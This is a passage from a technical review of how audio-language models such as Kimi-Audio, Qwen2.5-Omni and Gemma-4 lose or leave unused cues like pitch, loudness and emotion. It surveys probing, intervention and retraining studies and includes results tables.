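- **The choice of recordings.** Kimi-Audio scored 50.6% on more varied English speech and 52.9% on spontaneous speech in five other languages.
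- **The words.** The researchers replaced the sentences with sine waves, which are pure tones without any language, and repeated the test for pitch, volume, noise and vibration.

Models did slightly better with the sine waves. MiMo-Audio reached 64.2% on noise and Kimi-Audio 57.5% on volume, but most scores stayed at or near 50%. In the conflict items, models often followed the words and neglected the voice. They mostly failed on the sine waves too, which contain no words, so distraction by speech can't be the main cause.

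### Two ways to fail

A model might fail to report a change because its vectors don't contain it, or because the model doesn't use that information in its answer. Ryu and Yanaka trained linear probes to tell rising clips from falling ones, using 12,000 clips per property from speakers who weren't in the test. The probes avoid SonicBench's averaging problem because they divide each recording into 16 slices and keep them in order.

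For volume, background noise and roughness, the probes were almost perfect even on the last layer of the language model, so the model failed only at the output layer, which turns the final vector into text. For most other properties, including pitch and speed, the information was readable in the early layers, but much less of it remained by the last layer.

The researchers confirmed the difference by retraining Kimi-Audio on one property at a time with LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They applied LoRA only to the output layer in one version and to every linear layer in the other.

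| Property | People (%) | Kimi-Audio, original (%) | Output layer retrained (%) | All linear layers retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 100.0 | 50.5 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Background noise | 100.0 | 56.5 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Pitch | 84.7 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 98.7 |
| Distortion | 86.0 | 51.6 | 52.2 | 88.5 |
| Clarity | 90.7 | 53.6 | 57.4 | 87.0 |
| Vibration | 99.3 | 47.6 | 53.3 | 99.2 |

Retraining the output layer was enough for volume and noise, and also for roughness, where it reached at least 88%. It helped little with the other properties in the table, which needed changes deeper in the model.

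MiMo-Audio's roughness score of about 43% points to the same problem at the output. With 2,400 clips, that is too far below 50% to be luck, so the model must have detected something about the change and attached the wrong word to it. Kimi-Audio's accuracy on roughness and noise also moved well above or below chance when the researchers swapped in the name of a different property, so the link between the sound and the word seems faulty.

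Ryu and Yanaka hypothesise that volume and noise survive because any short stretch of sound reveals them, while speed requires a comparison over a longer stretch. The hypothesis fits speed better than pitch, which a listener can also judge from a fraction of a second.

The retrained models sometimes improved on properties related to the one they were trained on, but on others they fell far below chance because they had learned a rule that gave the wrong answers. Ryu and Yanaka then tested whether training on volume or pitch also helps a model recognise emotion in the *Friends* dialogue of MELD. Kimi-Audio's macro-F1 fell from 41.3% to 37.7% after training on volume and to 34.2% after training on pitch. After the pitch training, the model labelled as joyful about a quarter of the clips that it had previously called neutral. Near-perfect scores on artificial changes therefore came with worse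 recognition of emotion in dialogue, at least when the training covered only one property.

### Why Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher elsewhere

These results seem to conflict with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 75% on questions about the speaker and the recording as a whole. One reason is that none of the four studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newest model in any of them was Gemini 3 Flash. In the pain study by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always picked the higher-pitched or louder of two clips, so it would probably beat most of the SonicBench scores for those two properties.

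Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. Sex, emotion and number of speakers are natural categories that people often mention in the text and audio descriptions models learn from. People rarely describe a recording as losing eight bits of depth halfway through. SonicBench found a similar contrast. Qwen3-Omni scored 99% on texture, where the sounds have everyday names such as rain and fire, and 51% on distance. Step-Audio 2 mini scored 95% on texture and 55% over all 12 properties.

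Kimi-Audio was tested on both SonicBench and VocalGrad, so its results can be compared without a change of model. It picked the louder of two clips 66% of the time and the higher-pitched one 79% of the time on SonicBench, but was only 50.5% accurate on VocalGrad at judging whether volume or pitch rose or fell within a sentence. SonicBench's pitch items use musical notes, so VocalGrad's use of speech may account for some of the difference. Gradual change doesn't explain the gap, because Kimi-Audio reached only 52.8% even when the property jumped suddenly halfway through. These models seem to be worse at judging how a sound changes than at judging its overall properties. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar weakness in the pain study, where it did worse than chance at finding the clip whose loudness varied more.

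## Where in the model the cue is lost

Kimi-Audio often picks the louder of two clips but can't tell whether a voice grows louder within a sentence. Its answers don't show whether the change was lost from its vectors or was still there but unused. To find out, researchers check three places where a cue could be lost: the audio encoder, the projection that passes the encoder's output to the language model, and the language model itself, including the step that turns its last vector into an answer.

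### How a linear probe works

The main tool is the linear probe. To find out whether a model's vectors contain the speaker's sex, for example, researchers take these steps:

1. They run recordings of known men and women through the model and leave its weights unchanged.
2. They save the vectors that one layer computes for the audio and usually average them over time, so that each recording becomes a single vector $h$.
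3. On some of the recordings, they train a classifier that multiplies $h$ by a table of weights $W$, adds a constant $b$ for each label and turns the results into probabilities:

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

4. They test the classifier on the remaining recordings, preferably of other speakers. Its accuracy is called the readout of that layer.
5. They repeat this for other layers and also put the question to the model in the normal way.

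The utilization gap is then the readout minus the model's own accuracy.

Testing on new recordings matters because, with thousands of numbers per vector and a few hundred recordings, a linear classifier can fit almost any training labels, even random ones. A probe can also beat guessing on a network that has learned nothing, so only the difference between the trained and the random network is evidence of what training preserved. To measure that difference, Peng and Nuchged ran the same probe on copies of each audio encoder with random weights. On questions and statements with nearly identical words, the probe scored 55% with the random copy of Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder and 81% with the trained one. On VESUS, the larger of their emotion collections, it scored between 34% and 44% with the random encoders of three models, while guessing would give 25%.

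### The encoder

Audio Flamingo 3 loses some cues before its language model receives them. Pang and colleagues probed every second layer of the model, from the start of the encoder to the end of the language model, on the VoxParadox clips. For comparisons of pitch, loudness, speed and vocal range, the probes recovered more information from early or middle encoder layers than from the last one, which normally feeds the language model. They often recovered even less after the projection. Qwen2-Audio also lost information about these comparisons in its deeper encoder layers.

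The probes may cause part of this decline. Like SonicBench's probes, they average the vectors over the whole clip, which blurs the order of the three versions, and these questions ask about that order.

The VoxParadox gender questions have the opposite problem, because a probe could answer them without detecting the voice. The speaker always claims to be the other sex, so the probe only has to recognise the claim and reverse it. The same shortcut may work on emotion, because VoxParadox pairs happy with sad and angry with neutral. Pang and colleagues repeated the test on natural speech from VoxCeleb2, which has no such false claims. For several cues, probe accuracy again fell in the late encoder or at the projection, and on many tasks it was still well above the model's own accuracy. The main findings therefore don't depend on the shortcut.

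Speaking style, by contrast, can become easier to read in the later layers of an encoder trained only to transcribe. *Heard but Not Heeded* used Expresso, a collection in which four people say the same sentences in seven styles, including whispering, laughing and sounding sad. Probes were trained on three speakers and tested on the fourth. In Whisper's encoder, probe accuracy rose from 50% at the first layer to 83% at layer 24, compared with 14% for chance. The style and pitch results are compatible if a whisper or a laugh affects most of a recording while a pitch comparison depends on precise differences between particular moments.

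Phi4-MM is the clearest case of a loss in the encoder. On two emotion collections, the readout peaked at about 84% around the middle of its encoder, but that information was lost before the projection. On VESUS, Phi4-MM's readout never exceeded 52%, while readouts from the other three models' encoders reached about 72% on the same recordings. Phi4-MM's encoder did keep the difference between a question and a statement, for which the readout was 79% at the projection.

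If the last encoder layers were the main obstacle, giving the language model the output of earlier layers should help. Pang and colleagues added the output of encoder layers 5 and 15 to the usual input of Audio Flamingo 3's language model, and trained only the new projectors. Accuracy on VoxParadox rose from 17.4% to 19.8%, and to 20.8% when they gave layer 5 more weight. The gain is small, but the language model had not been trained to use these extra vectors, so the test doesn't rule out a substantial loss in the encoder.

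### The projection

The projection changes the vectors a great deal without removing much information about style. *Heard but Not Heeded* measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of vectors and gives 1 if they have the same geometry. In Qwen2-Audio, the CKA between different styles of the same sentences fell from about 0.95 to 0.60 at the projection, so the styles became more distinct. The readout barely moved:

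| Where the probe reads | Qwen2-Audio (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni (%) | Chroma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoder layer | 82.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| After the projection | 78.5 | 81.3 | – |
| Entry to the decoder | 78.5 | 81.2 | 57.2 |
| Middle of the decoder | 79.1 | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| Last layer | 78.7 | 73.6 | 59.5 |
| The model's own description of the tone | 19.7 | 53.7 | 22.6 |

In the first two systems, the decoder is the language model. In Chroma, a spoken dialogue model that can clone voices, the encoder feeds a 36-layer language model, and the layers that the table calls the decoder come after it. *Heard but Not Heeded* did not probe those 36 layers because the CKA between styles was nearly 1 there, and it concluded that style had collapsed completely. But its own result for Whisper contradicts that reasoning, because a probe could still tell the styles apart about 80% of the time when the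 CKA between them was 0.92 to 1.

The recovery in Chroma from 57.2% to 79.9% also makes a complete collapse unlikely. The words are the same in every style, so later layers can't recover the style from the text. Either the information was present at the entry in a form the averaged probe couldn't detect, or it arrived through positions the probe didn't cover.

Pang and colleagues found drops at Audio Flamingo 3's projection, while Peng and Nuchged found that the model's emotion and intonation cues were still far above the random baseline there. These results seem to conflict, but both can be right because the drops are clearest for fine comparisons of sound, and emotion and intonation are broader categories.

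### The language model and its answer

A utilization gap can occur in a model without an audio encoder, such as Gemma-4 12B. Peng and colleagues joined two utterances by the same speaker with half a second of silence between them, and raised the pitch of one and lowered that of the other so that they differed by 1.5 to 8 semitones. A probe at layer 4 of 48 identified the higher utterance 97.9% of the time, but the model answered only 49.4% of the same questions correctly, which is no better than guessing. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe at layer 2 was 88.0% accurate, and the model's answers were 54.3% accurate.

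In Gemma, readout accuracy for sex, accent, emotion, background scene, pitch and the stressed word fell between layers 10 and 25. By the last layer, readout accuracy for sex was 56.6%, close to the model's 52.4% accuracy on IEMOCAP. In this model, the information seems to disappear, or at least become much harder to extract, before the model answers. The decline starts near the end of the first dozen layers, which Harwath and colleagues found to act like a built-in encoder.

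In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the accuracy of several readouts fell between layers 2 and 11. But the readout of which word the speaker had drawn out was still 96.2% accurate at the last layer. The model answered that question correctly only 37.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the cue had little effect on the answer even though it was still present. VocalGrad also found that some cues last longer than others. Its probes could read changes in volume to the end, while changes in pitch were mostly lost on the way.

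Peng and Nuchged looked more closely at the last stage. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step, at every layer, to the vector from which the model generates its answer. This gives each clip a score for one answer against another, such as "question" against "statement". They then calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question scores higher than a randomly chosen statement. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

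A model can score every question higher than every statement and still never answer "question". Suppose every question scores −2, every statement scores −5, and the model answers "question" only when the score is above 0. It will then label every recording a statement. DeSTA2.5-Audio behaved much like this. It labeled every recording a statement, even though a linear classifier separated its vectors for questions and statements perfectly.

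The tests covered four models on intonation and two emotion collections, giving 11 usable combinations. In seven of these, the cue was clearly present in the late layers (an AUC of at least 0.75), but the model's answers used only part of it. The exceptions were Phi4-MM on both emotion collections, Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS, where even the late layers had only a weak signal, and Audio Flamingo 3 on CREMA-D, where the model used almost all of the cue. The evidence is weaker for intonation than for emotion, because in three of the four models the probe extracted only 0.23 to 0.41 bits of a possible 1 bit about whether a clip was a question, with wide margins of error.

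The answers in *Heard but Not Heeded* depended on the words to very different degrees. The study compared how strongly a model's description of the tone was associated with the sentence and with the speaking style:

$$\text{leakage ratio} = \frac{\text{NMI}(\text{description}, \text{sentence})}{\text{NMI}(\text{description}, \text{sentence}) + \text{NMI}(\text{description}, \text{style})}$$

NMI is normalised mutual information, which is 0 if knowing one variable gives no information about the other. Qwen2-Audio's ratio was $0.2335 / (0.2335 + 0.0056) = 0.977$, so its descriptions depended almost entirely on the sentence. Chroma's was 0.844, and it described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including the whisper and the laugh. Qwen2.5-Omni's ratio was only 0.272. Having far more sentences than styles raises the ratio, but the order of the models stayed the same when the study grouped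 the sentences into seven clusters.

Qwen2.5-Omni describes the tone far more accurately than Qwen2-Audio, even though its style readout falls to 73.6% while Qwen2-Audio's stays near 79% through all its layers. How well a model preserves a cue is therefore a poor guide to how much the model uses it.

### A readable cue may not be a usable one

The size of a utilization gap depends on how much help the probe gets. Probes learn from labelled examples of the exact question, and the models usually get none. In the pitch and word-length tests by Peng and colleagues, the probe also received the boundaries of each utterance or word, so it could average the vectors within each one and compare the averages. The model had to find the boundaries itself. Finding the words is a large part of identifying which one is drawn out. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the gap alone doesn't prove that models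 leave available information unused.

The scoring can widen the gap too. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, the probe chose among the seven styles, but the models described the tone in their own words and a program searched the descriptions for keywords. Qwen2.5-Omni called some sad speech "sleepy", which is reasonable for slow, low-energy speech but was marked wrong. The difference between 85% and 54% therefore comes partly from using two different tests. The scoring can't explain all of Qwen2-Audio's result, because the prompt listed "whispering" as an example and the model still recognised only 1.2% of the whispers, while Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 93.9%.

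Linear probes can also understate what the vectors contain, since they can't use information in a more complex form. That seems to matter little here. *Heard but Not Heeded* tried a small neural network at each of 19 layers, which scored on average one point lower than the linear probe. Pang and colleagues got nearly identical curves from linear probes and from networks with three and five layers.

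### What interventions add

A probe is a separate classifier, and the language model may not use the pattern that the probe relies on. Researchers can test this by changing the vectors while the model runs and checking whether its answer changes.

Peng and Nuchged averaged the vectors of, say, angry clips ($\mu^+$) and neutral clips ($\mu^-$) at the layer with the highest AUC, and added the difference to the vector at the answer position:

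$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives a stronger push towards "angry". In all 18 combinations of model and contrast, the push moved the answer in the expected direction. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 36.6% of the angry clips in CREMA-D without the push and all of them with $\alpha = 2$.

The same push also made the model label some neutral clips "angry", so it isn't a repair. The experiment shows that the late layers' emotion signal is connected to the answer, but not that the model could tell the two emotions apart if it relied more on the signal.

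They also replaced the vector with one from a real recording of the same speaker saying the same words with the opposite emotion. On VESUS, all 16 changes went in the expected direction. In Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, the replacement changed the odds of the answer by a factor of 27 to 180 (3.3 to 5.2 in log-odds). In Phi4-MM, whose encoder had lost most of the emotion, the odds changed by a factor of less than two. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, by Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, identified individual neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 that affect how the models recognise particular emotions.

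Banerjee and colleagues intervened on cases where a false written claim contradicted the sound. They traced only Qwen2-Audio, the model most biased towards text among those that passed their hearing test. A probe identified the speaker's sex perfectly from encoder layer 13 onwards and after the projection. They then estimated how much each internal component contributed to the answer, and the text's total contribution was about 18 times the audio's. Sex is the easiest cue to detect, so the perfect probe score doesn't prove that emotion also reached the language model intact.

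Multiplying the audio vectors by five to strengthen the audio didn't help. The model followed the false claim as often as before, and its accuracy on a separate check of its basic ability fell from 100% to 10%. Back-patching, which copies the audio vectors from a late layer into an early one so that the model processes them again, had no measurable benefit either. It also failed on the task it was designed for, where it corrected 14 of 300 answers and made 12 others wrong, so its failure here is weak evidence about how the model handles voices.

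Weakening the text worked better, but only if they blocked it in the right places. Stopping the final answer token from drawing on the false claim changed almost nothing, because the question and the answer options had already absorbed the claim. Stopping every token after the claim from drawing on it had a much larger effect:

| Multiple-choice questions | Emotion, no blocking (%) | Emotion, blocked (%) | Identity, no blocking (%) | Identity, blocked (%) |
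|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that follow the false claim | 98.3 | 15.0 | 93.3 | 28.3 |
| Answers that match the audio | 0.0 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 71.7 |
| Accuracy on the basic-ability check | 100.0 | 36.7 | 100.0 | 80.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, the effect appears only in free answers, but these results are for multiple choice. Free answers differ in that blocking worked there with few side effects. Blocking in layers 10 to 21 alone reduced text-following on emotion to 38%, and accuracy on items where the text and audio agreed rose from 76.7% to 90.0%. The 38% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 57%. The block also removes true claims as readily as false ones, so it would be a poor permanent fix.

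### Which layers matter

The studies disagree about where the language model's information on a cue is greatest:

| Model | Cue | Vectors examined | Best layer of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B | which utterance is higher in pitch | audio | 4 of 48 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | which utterance is higher in pitch | audio | 2 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | speaking style | audio | the entry, then a slow decline |
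| Audio Flamingo 3 | emotion (VESUS) | answer position | 25 of 28 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | emotion (VESUS) | answer position | 32 of 32 |

Most of this disagreement comes from which positions the researchers examined. The vectors at the audio positions contain information about the sound from the first layer onward. The vector at the answer position starts with no information from the recording, and attention brings the cue there over several layers. In the same model, a cue can therefore be easiest to read in early layers at the audio positions and in late layers at the answer position.

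There is less evidence about when the model transfers the cue in the stages between. Banerjee and colleagues found that the audio's influence in Qwen2-Audio peaked at layer 9 and had nearly vanished by the late layers. In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) changed internal vectors in DeSTA, Qwen and Voxtral models to see which vectors affected the answer. They found that DeSTA combines sound and text gradually, while the Qwen and Voxtral models do so abruptly. A layer that matters in one model may therefore not matter in another.

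Where the loss occurs also depends on the cue. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the readout for pitch, accent and loudness drops within the first dozen layers, while the readout for speaking style loses only about eight points across the whole language model. These results give a reason to change the early layers to improve the model's use of pitch, but no such clear target for speaking style.

### Causes in training

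The first possible cause is that the encoder was trained to transcribe speech, which rewards the same output for every voice. The best evidence comes from CLAP, the kind of encoder used in Audio Flamingo 2, which wasn't trained to transcribe. Pang and colleagues found that CLAP's readouts stayed level or rose towards the last layer, while those of Whisper-based encoders declined for several cues.

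However, HuBERT's readouts also declined, and HuBERT was trained to predict hidden stretches of speech without transcripts, so transcription can't be the only training that has this effect. Training on transcription also doesn't harm every cue, since speaking style is easier to read from Whisper's later layers. It may explain why fine differences in pitch and loudness fade in the encoder, but it can't explain why a model ignores a cue that reaches its last layer.

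Another explanation is that the language model learned from huge amounts of text before it received any sound, and so relies on words when it can. In Qwen2-Audio, text contributed 18 times as much as audio, and amplifying the audio vectors didn't change the model's answers. Both findings fit this explanation. *Heard but Not Heeded* argues that later training can overcome this reliance on text. Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni have similar encoders and related language models, but Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions follow the voice much more closely. The study attributes this to Qwen2.5-Omni's additional training in generating speech.

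The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the two models also have different projectors and different numbers of layers, and the later one may have had better training data. Chroma also learned to generate speech, but it described tone almost as badly as Qwen2-Audio. The study's explanation is that the part of Chroma that writes text didn't have this training, which is possible but makes the claim about speech training harder to test. Qwen2.5-Omni learned to generate speech too, and Peng and Nuchged found that it underused intonation and emotion.

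The last proposed cause is that many training questions can be answered from the words alone. If a speaker says "I am really, really happy" and the model already gives "happy" a probability of 0.98 from the words, its loss is $-\ln 0.98$, or 0.02, and using the voice can reduce it by at most that much. If a neutral sentence is equally likely to be spoken with any of four emotions, the loss from the words alone is $-\ln 0.25$, or 1.39, and only the voice can reduce it. A training set made mostly of the first kind of question does little to train the model to use the voice. Pang and colleagues point out that the words and the voice usually agree in large speech collections, so questions answerable from the words are likely to be common.

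There is little direct evidence for this. Foo and colleagues showed that audio training made Audio Flamingo 3 much better at answering without the recording, so it had learned something from the text of the questions. Peng and colleagues got large gains by training on questions that could be answered only from the sound, but their training data also taught the models the format of the test questions. A clean test would train two copies of one model on the same recordings, one with questions that can be answered from the words and one with questions that can't, and compare their utilization gaps.

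## What retraining and added descriptions recover

Which repairs fix a failure can indicate its cause. If a cue reaches the language model but goes unused, a little training of that model should recover it. If the encoder has lost the cue, training the language model alone should achieve little, but giving it access to earlier encoder layers should help. If the model can identify the cue but outputs a refusal, changing the decoding method may be enough.

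### Training the layers where cues fade

Peng and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) only in the layers where their probes found cues becoming harder to read. These were layers 10 to 25 of Gemma-4 12B and 2 to 11 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The training set had 103,878 questions on 219 hours of audio, about 80% of it audiobook readings. For some questions the researchers set the right answer themselves, for example by changing a recording's pitch. None of the recordings came from the six test benchmarks.

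Training on questions about sound can make a model worse at understanding words. To prevent this, the researchers added a "content anchor" of 16,000 questions, mostly about what was said. On these questions, training penalises any change from the original model's answers. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta), \qquad \text{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta) = \sum_v p_{\text{base}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{base}}(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

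$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss on the acoustic questions. The KL divergence measures how far the retrained model's probabilities $p_\theta$ have moved from the original model's $p_{\text{base}}$ over all possible pieces of text $v$. If the original model gave option A a probability of 0.9 and option B 0.1, and the retrained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. With $\lambda = 16$, the penalty is 3.6. Guessing among four options on an acoustic question gives a loss of only 1.39, so the penalty strongly discourages such a shift.

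| Accuracy (%) | Lexical tasks | Attribute tasks | Structure tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B, original | 78.3 | 34.7 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-4 12B, retrained | 79.1 | 53.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, original | 83.4 | 56.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, retrained | 83.7 | 69.5 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 75.3 | 75.4 |

The retrained Qwen model outperformed Gemini on structure tasks, such as finding the stressed word, and its accuracy on lexical tasks hardly changed. But Gemini had not been trained on these kinds of question.

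Peng and colleagues then varied the recipe. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points.

| Training | Lexical | Attribute | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layers 10–25 | +0.8 | +18.9 | +30.8 |
| Gemma, layers 10–25, no anchor | −10.5 | +16.5 | +35.2 |
| Gemma, layers 0–15 | +1.1 | +20.3 | +16.3 |
| Gemma, layers 32–47 | +0.2 | +8.2 | +11.4 |
| Gemma, all 48 layers | −2.5 | +17.2 | +34.9 |
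| Qwen, layers 2–11 | +0.3 | +12.8 | +44.4 |
| Qwen, layers 2–11, no anchor | −5.6 | +13.6 | +49.6 |
| Qwen, layers 18–27 | −1.0 | +7.8 | +19.2 |
| Qwen, all 28 layers | +0.7 | +13.8 | +44.4 |

Without the anchor, the models lost 5.6 to 10.5 points on lexical tasks and gained only about five more on structure tasks. Training late layers recovered much less, as expected if the cue has already faded by then. Training every layer worked about as well as training the chosen range but adjusted about three times as many weights. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, also analysed the layers before choosing which to train, and added a classifier. Their method did better than training all layers.

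The gain also depends on the starting score. In *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026), LoRA training helped most with the encoders that had the weakest results beforehand. With Whisper-Tiny, which started strong, most scores barely changed, but one for describing environmental sounds fell sharply.

For a model to follow speech over a false transcript, its language model also has to be trained. Billa retrained Ultravox on items with a wrong number or adjective in the transcript and tested it on other errors, such as a missing "not". Training only the projection made the model follow the false transcript more often, while training the language model with LoRA made it follow the transcript less often. Both versions became less accurate when given only the recording.

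### Giving the language model earlier encoder layers

To make up for losses inside the encoder, Pang and colleagues built a mixer that gives the language model a blend of five encoder layers (5, 15, 25, 30 and the last) and sets the blend according to the question. A small text model turns the question into a vector, from which a small network calculates a weight $\alpha_l$ for each layer. The weights sum to 1, and the language model receives

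$$\tilde{Z} = \sum_{l} \alpha_l\, P^{(l)}\big(H^{(l)}\big)$$

where $H^{(l)}$ is the output of encoder layer $l$ and $P^{(l)}$ is that layer's own projector. A question about pitch can then draw more on early layers than a question about meaning does.

They first trained the mixer and projectors, then the language model, on about 1.27 million examples. The last stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a correct answer $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$:

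$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta s), \qquad s = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_\theta(y^-)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model's probability for the correct answer, relative to the wrong one, rises compared with the frozen copy's. The wrong answer was picked at random from the other options, so it wasn't necessarily the one that the words suggested.

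| | VoxParadox (%) | MMSU, paralinguistic questions (%) | MMSU, all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Audio Flamingo 3** | 17.4 | 37.7 | 51.4 |
| retrained without mixer | 34.8 | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| retrained with mixer | 60.0 | 54.1 | 50.0 |
| retrained with mixer, then DPO | 65.2 | 54.8 | 50.6 |
| **Qwen2-Audio** | 14.9 | 34.4 | 50.8 |
| retrained without mixer | 45.7 | 49.4 | 50.7 |
| retrained with mixer | 68.7 | 65.2 | 53.3 |
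| retrained with mixer, then DPO | 72.3 | 63.3 | 55.4 |

Most of the benefit came from retraining with the mixer, and DPO added little on MMSU. The mixer helped most where the probes had found losses in the encoder. On pitch comparisons, Qwen2-Audio scored 36.5% without the mixer and 99.5% with it. The mixer didn't improve speaker identity, where the scores were 29.5% before and 26.0% after. The pitch result is good evidence that Qwen2-Audio's last encoder layer passes on too little information about pitch. Not every model has this problem, because Peng and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on MMSU's pitch comparisons from 32.3% to about 78% without changing its encoder.

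Training reduced Audio Flamingo 3's tendency to answer from the words rather than the voice, but didn't eliminate it. The model chose the false answer that matched the words on 68.5% of VoxParadox questions before training and on 22.6% after the full training. It then got 34.8% of the questions wrong, so about two thirds of its remaining errors were answers that matched the words.

### Better hearing or practice on the test

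Both studies trained models on the kinds of question they later tested. Peng and colleagues copied the formats of 34 test tasks, including the number of options and the answer words. Pang and colleagues built their pitch, loudness and speaker-counting questions by the same procedure as VoxParadox, but used real celebrity recordings in which speakers don't make false claims about their voices. Some of the gains could therefore come from familiarity with the test.

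If a model had only learned which answers are common in a format, it would also improve when a synthetic voice reads the transcript. Qwen2.5-Omni's structure accuracy on these readings rose by about 7 points, from 32.2% to 39.5%, compared with 44 points on the original recordings. In all four combinations of model and task class, the recording gain accounts for 69% to 94% of the improvement. The new skill therefore depends on the recording, but it could still be narrow, such as matching an answer word to a falling pitch.

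Peng and colleagues tested this by switching the adapter on only where the model processes the sound, or only where it processes the question and answer. If training had mostly taught the question format, the adapter should work mainly where the model processes the question and answer.

| Share of the full gain | Adapter on at audio positions only | Adapter on at text positions only |
|---|---|---|
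| Gemma-4 12B, attribute tasks | 76% | 22% |
| Gemma-4 12B, structure tasks | 57% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, attribute tasks | 68% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, structure tasks | 33% | 32% |

In three of the four cases, most of the gain came from processing the sound differently. The exception is Qwen's 44-point gain on structure tasks, the largest gain, where each position alone recovers about a third and the rest requires both. The experiment does not fully rule out practice as an explanation, because an adapter can also learn at the audio positions to emphasise the properties the test asks about.

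Probes on the retrained models suggest that most of the information was already present before retraining. Over 11 tasks, answer accuracy rose by about 27 points in both models, while last-layer readout accuracy rose by 6.7 points in Gemma and 11.0 in Qwen. On speaker counting, answer accuracy rose by more than 30 points and readout accuracy changed by less than 5 points. For the speaker's sex in Gemma, however, readout accuracy rose from 56.6% to 72.2%, so training also helped preserve some cues.

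Tasks without matching training questions are the clearest test of whether the skill is general. These include eight attribute and structure tasks and all the tasks that mix words and sound.

| Accuracy before and after (%) | Same format in training? | Gemma-4 12B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there more than one speaker? | yes | 51.5 → 99.0 | 78.5 → 99.0 |
| Number of turns in a dialogue | yes | 40.4 → 24.2 | 50.5 → 35.4 |
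| Loudness comparison | no | 17.8 → 23.8 | 25.7 → 58.4 |
| Reasoning from intonation | no | 63.6 → 85.7 | 74.0 → 87.0 |
| Reasoning from stress | no | 50.0 → 72.7 | 47.3 → 64.5 |
| Reasoning from pauses | no | 50.6 → 55.1 | 53.9 → 52.8 |
| Speaker demographics | no | 48.1 → 50.0 | 62.7 → 62.0 |

The gains on intonation and stress are the best evidence of better hearing, since these questions require the model to work out what the delivery implies. Performance on pauses and demographics did not improve. On the seven untrained tasks about emotion or sarcasm in conversation, which are among the closest to a phone call, average accuracy fell by 4.1 points in Gemma and rose by 4.3 in Qwen. Both models also became worse at counting turns, even though they were trained on a matching format.

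In a separate run, Peng and colleagues left all questions about sex and word stress out of Gemma's training. Accuracy on both still improved, and recording gain rose by about 60% as much as it did with full training. The training set still included related questions, such as those about a speaker's age, so the improvement is transfer between related skills. Training on a single property can also harm other skills. Kimi-Audio became worse at recognising emotion after it learned to judge rising and falling pitch.

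In the mixer study, retraining also made the models worse at non-paralinguistic questions, though this is hard to see in the total scores. Pang and colleagues note that Audio Flamingo 3's total MMSU score hardly changed, from 51.4% to 50.6%, and conclude that paralinguistic gains needn't come at the expense of broader understanding. But paralinguistic questions make up about 27% of MMSU, so a 17-point gain on them should have raised the total by 4.6 points. The model must therefore have lost about 7 points on the other questions. By the same calculation, Qwen2-Audio lost about 4. The training included some general audio questions, but nothing like the anchor's explicit penalty.

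### Writing the cue into the prompt

A written description of the sound gives the language model the cue as text, its most familiar form. In *Why Tell an Audio Language Model What It Can Already Hear?*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2026) measured six properties of each recording, including energy, pitch and voice quality, and sorted most of them into five levels, from very low to very high. They added these labels to the prompt and still gave the model the recording. The labels never named an emotion. They scored emotion recognition by unweighted average recall, the average of the accuracies on each emotion.

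On IEMOCAP with four emotions, Qwen2.5-Omni rose from 54.1% to 58.2% and Audio Flamingo 3 from 75.4% to 77.6%. On spontaneous German speech by children playing with a robot, the same models reached 24.0% and 26.9% with the labels, gains of 1.0 and 1.6 points. Guessing among the five categories there scores 20%. Audio Flamingo 3's high score on IEMOCAP may be partly due to familiarity with the data, since Peng and Nuchged note that its training data include widely used emotion collections.

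To find out whether the content of the labels mattered, Tsangko and colleagues gave Audio Flamingo 3 false ones on IEMOCAP:

| Labels in the prompt | Average recall (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 75.4 |
| correct | 77.6 |
| from a different recording | 76.0 |
| random | 75.9 |
| opposite, such as "very high" for "very low" | 75.8 |

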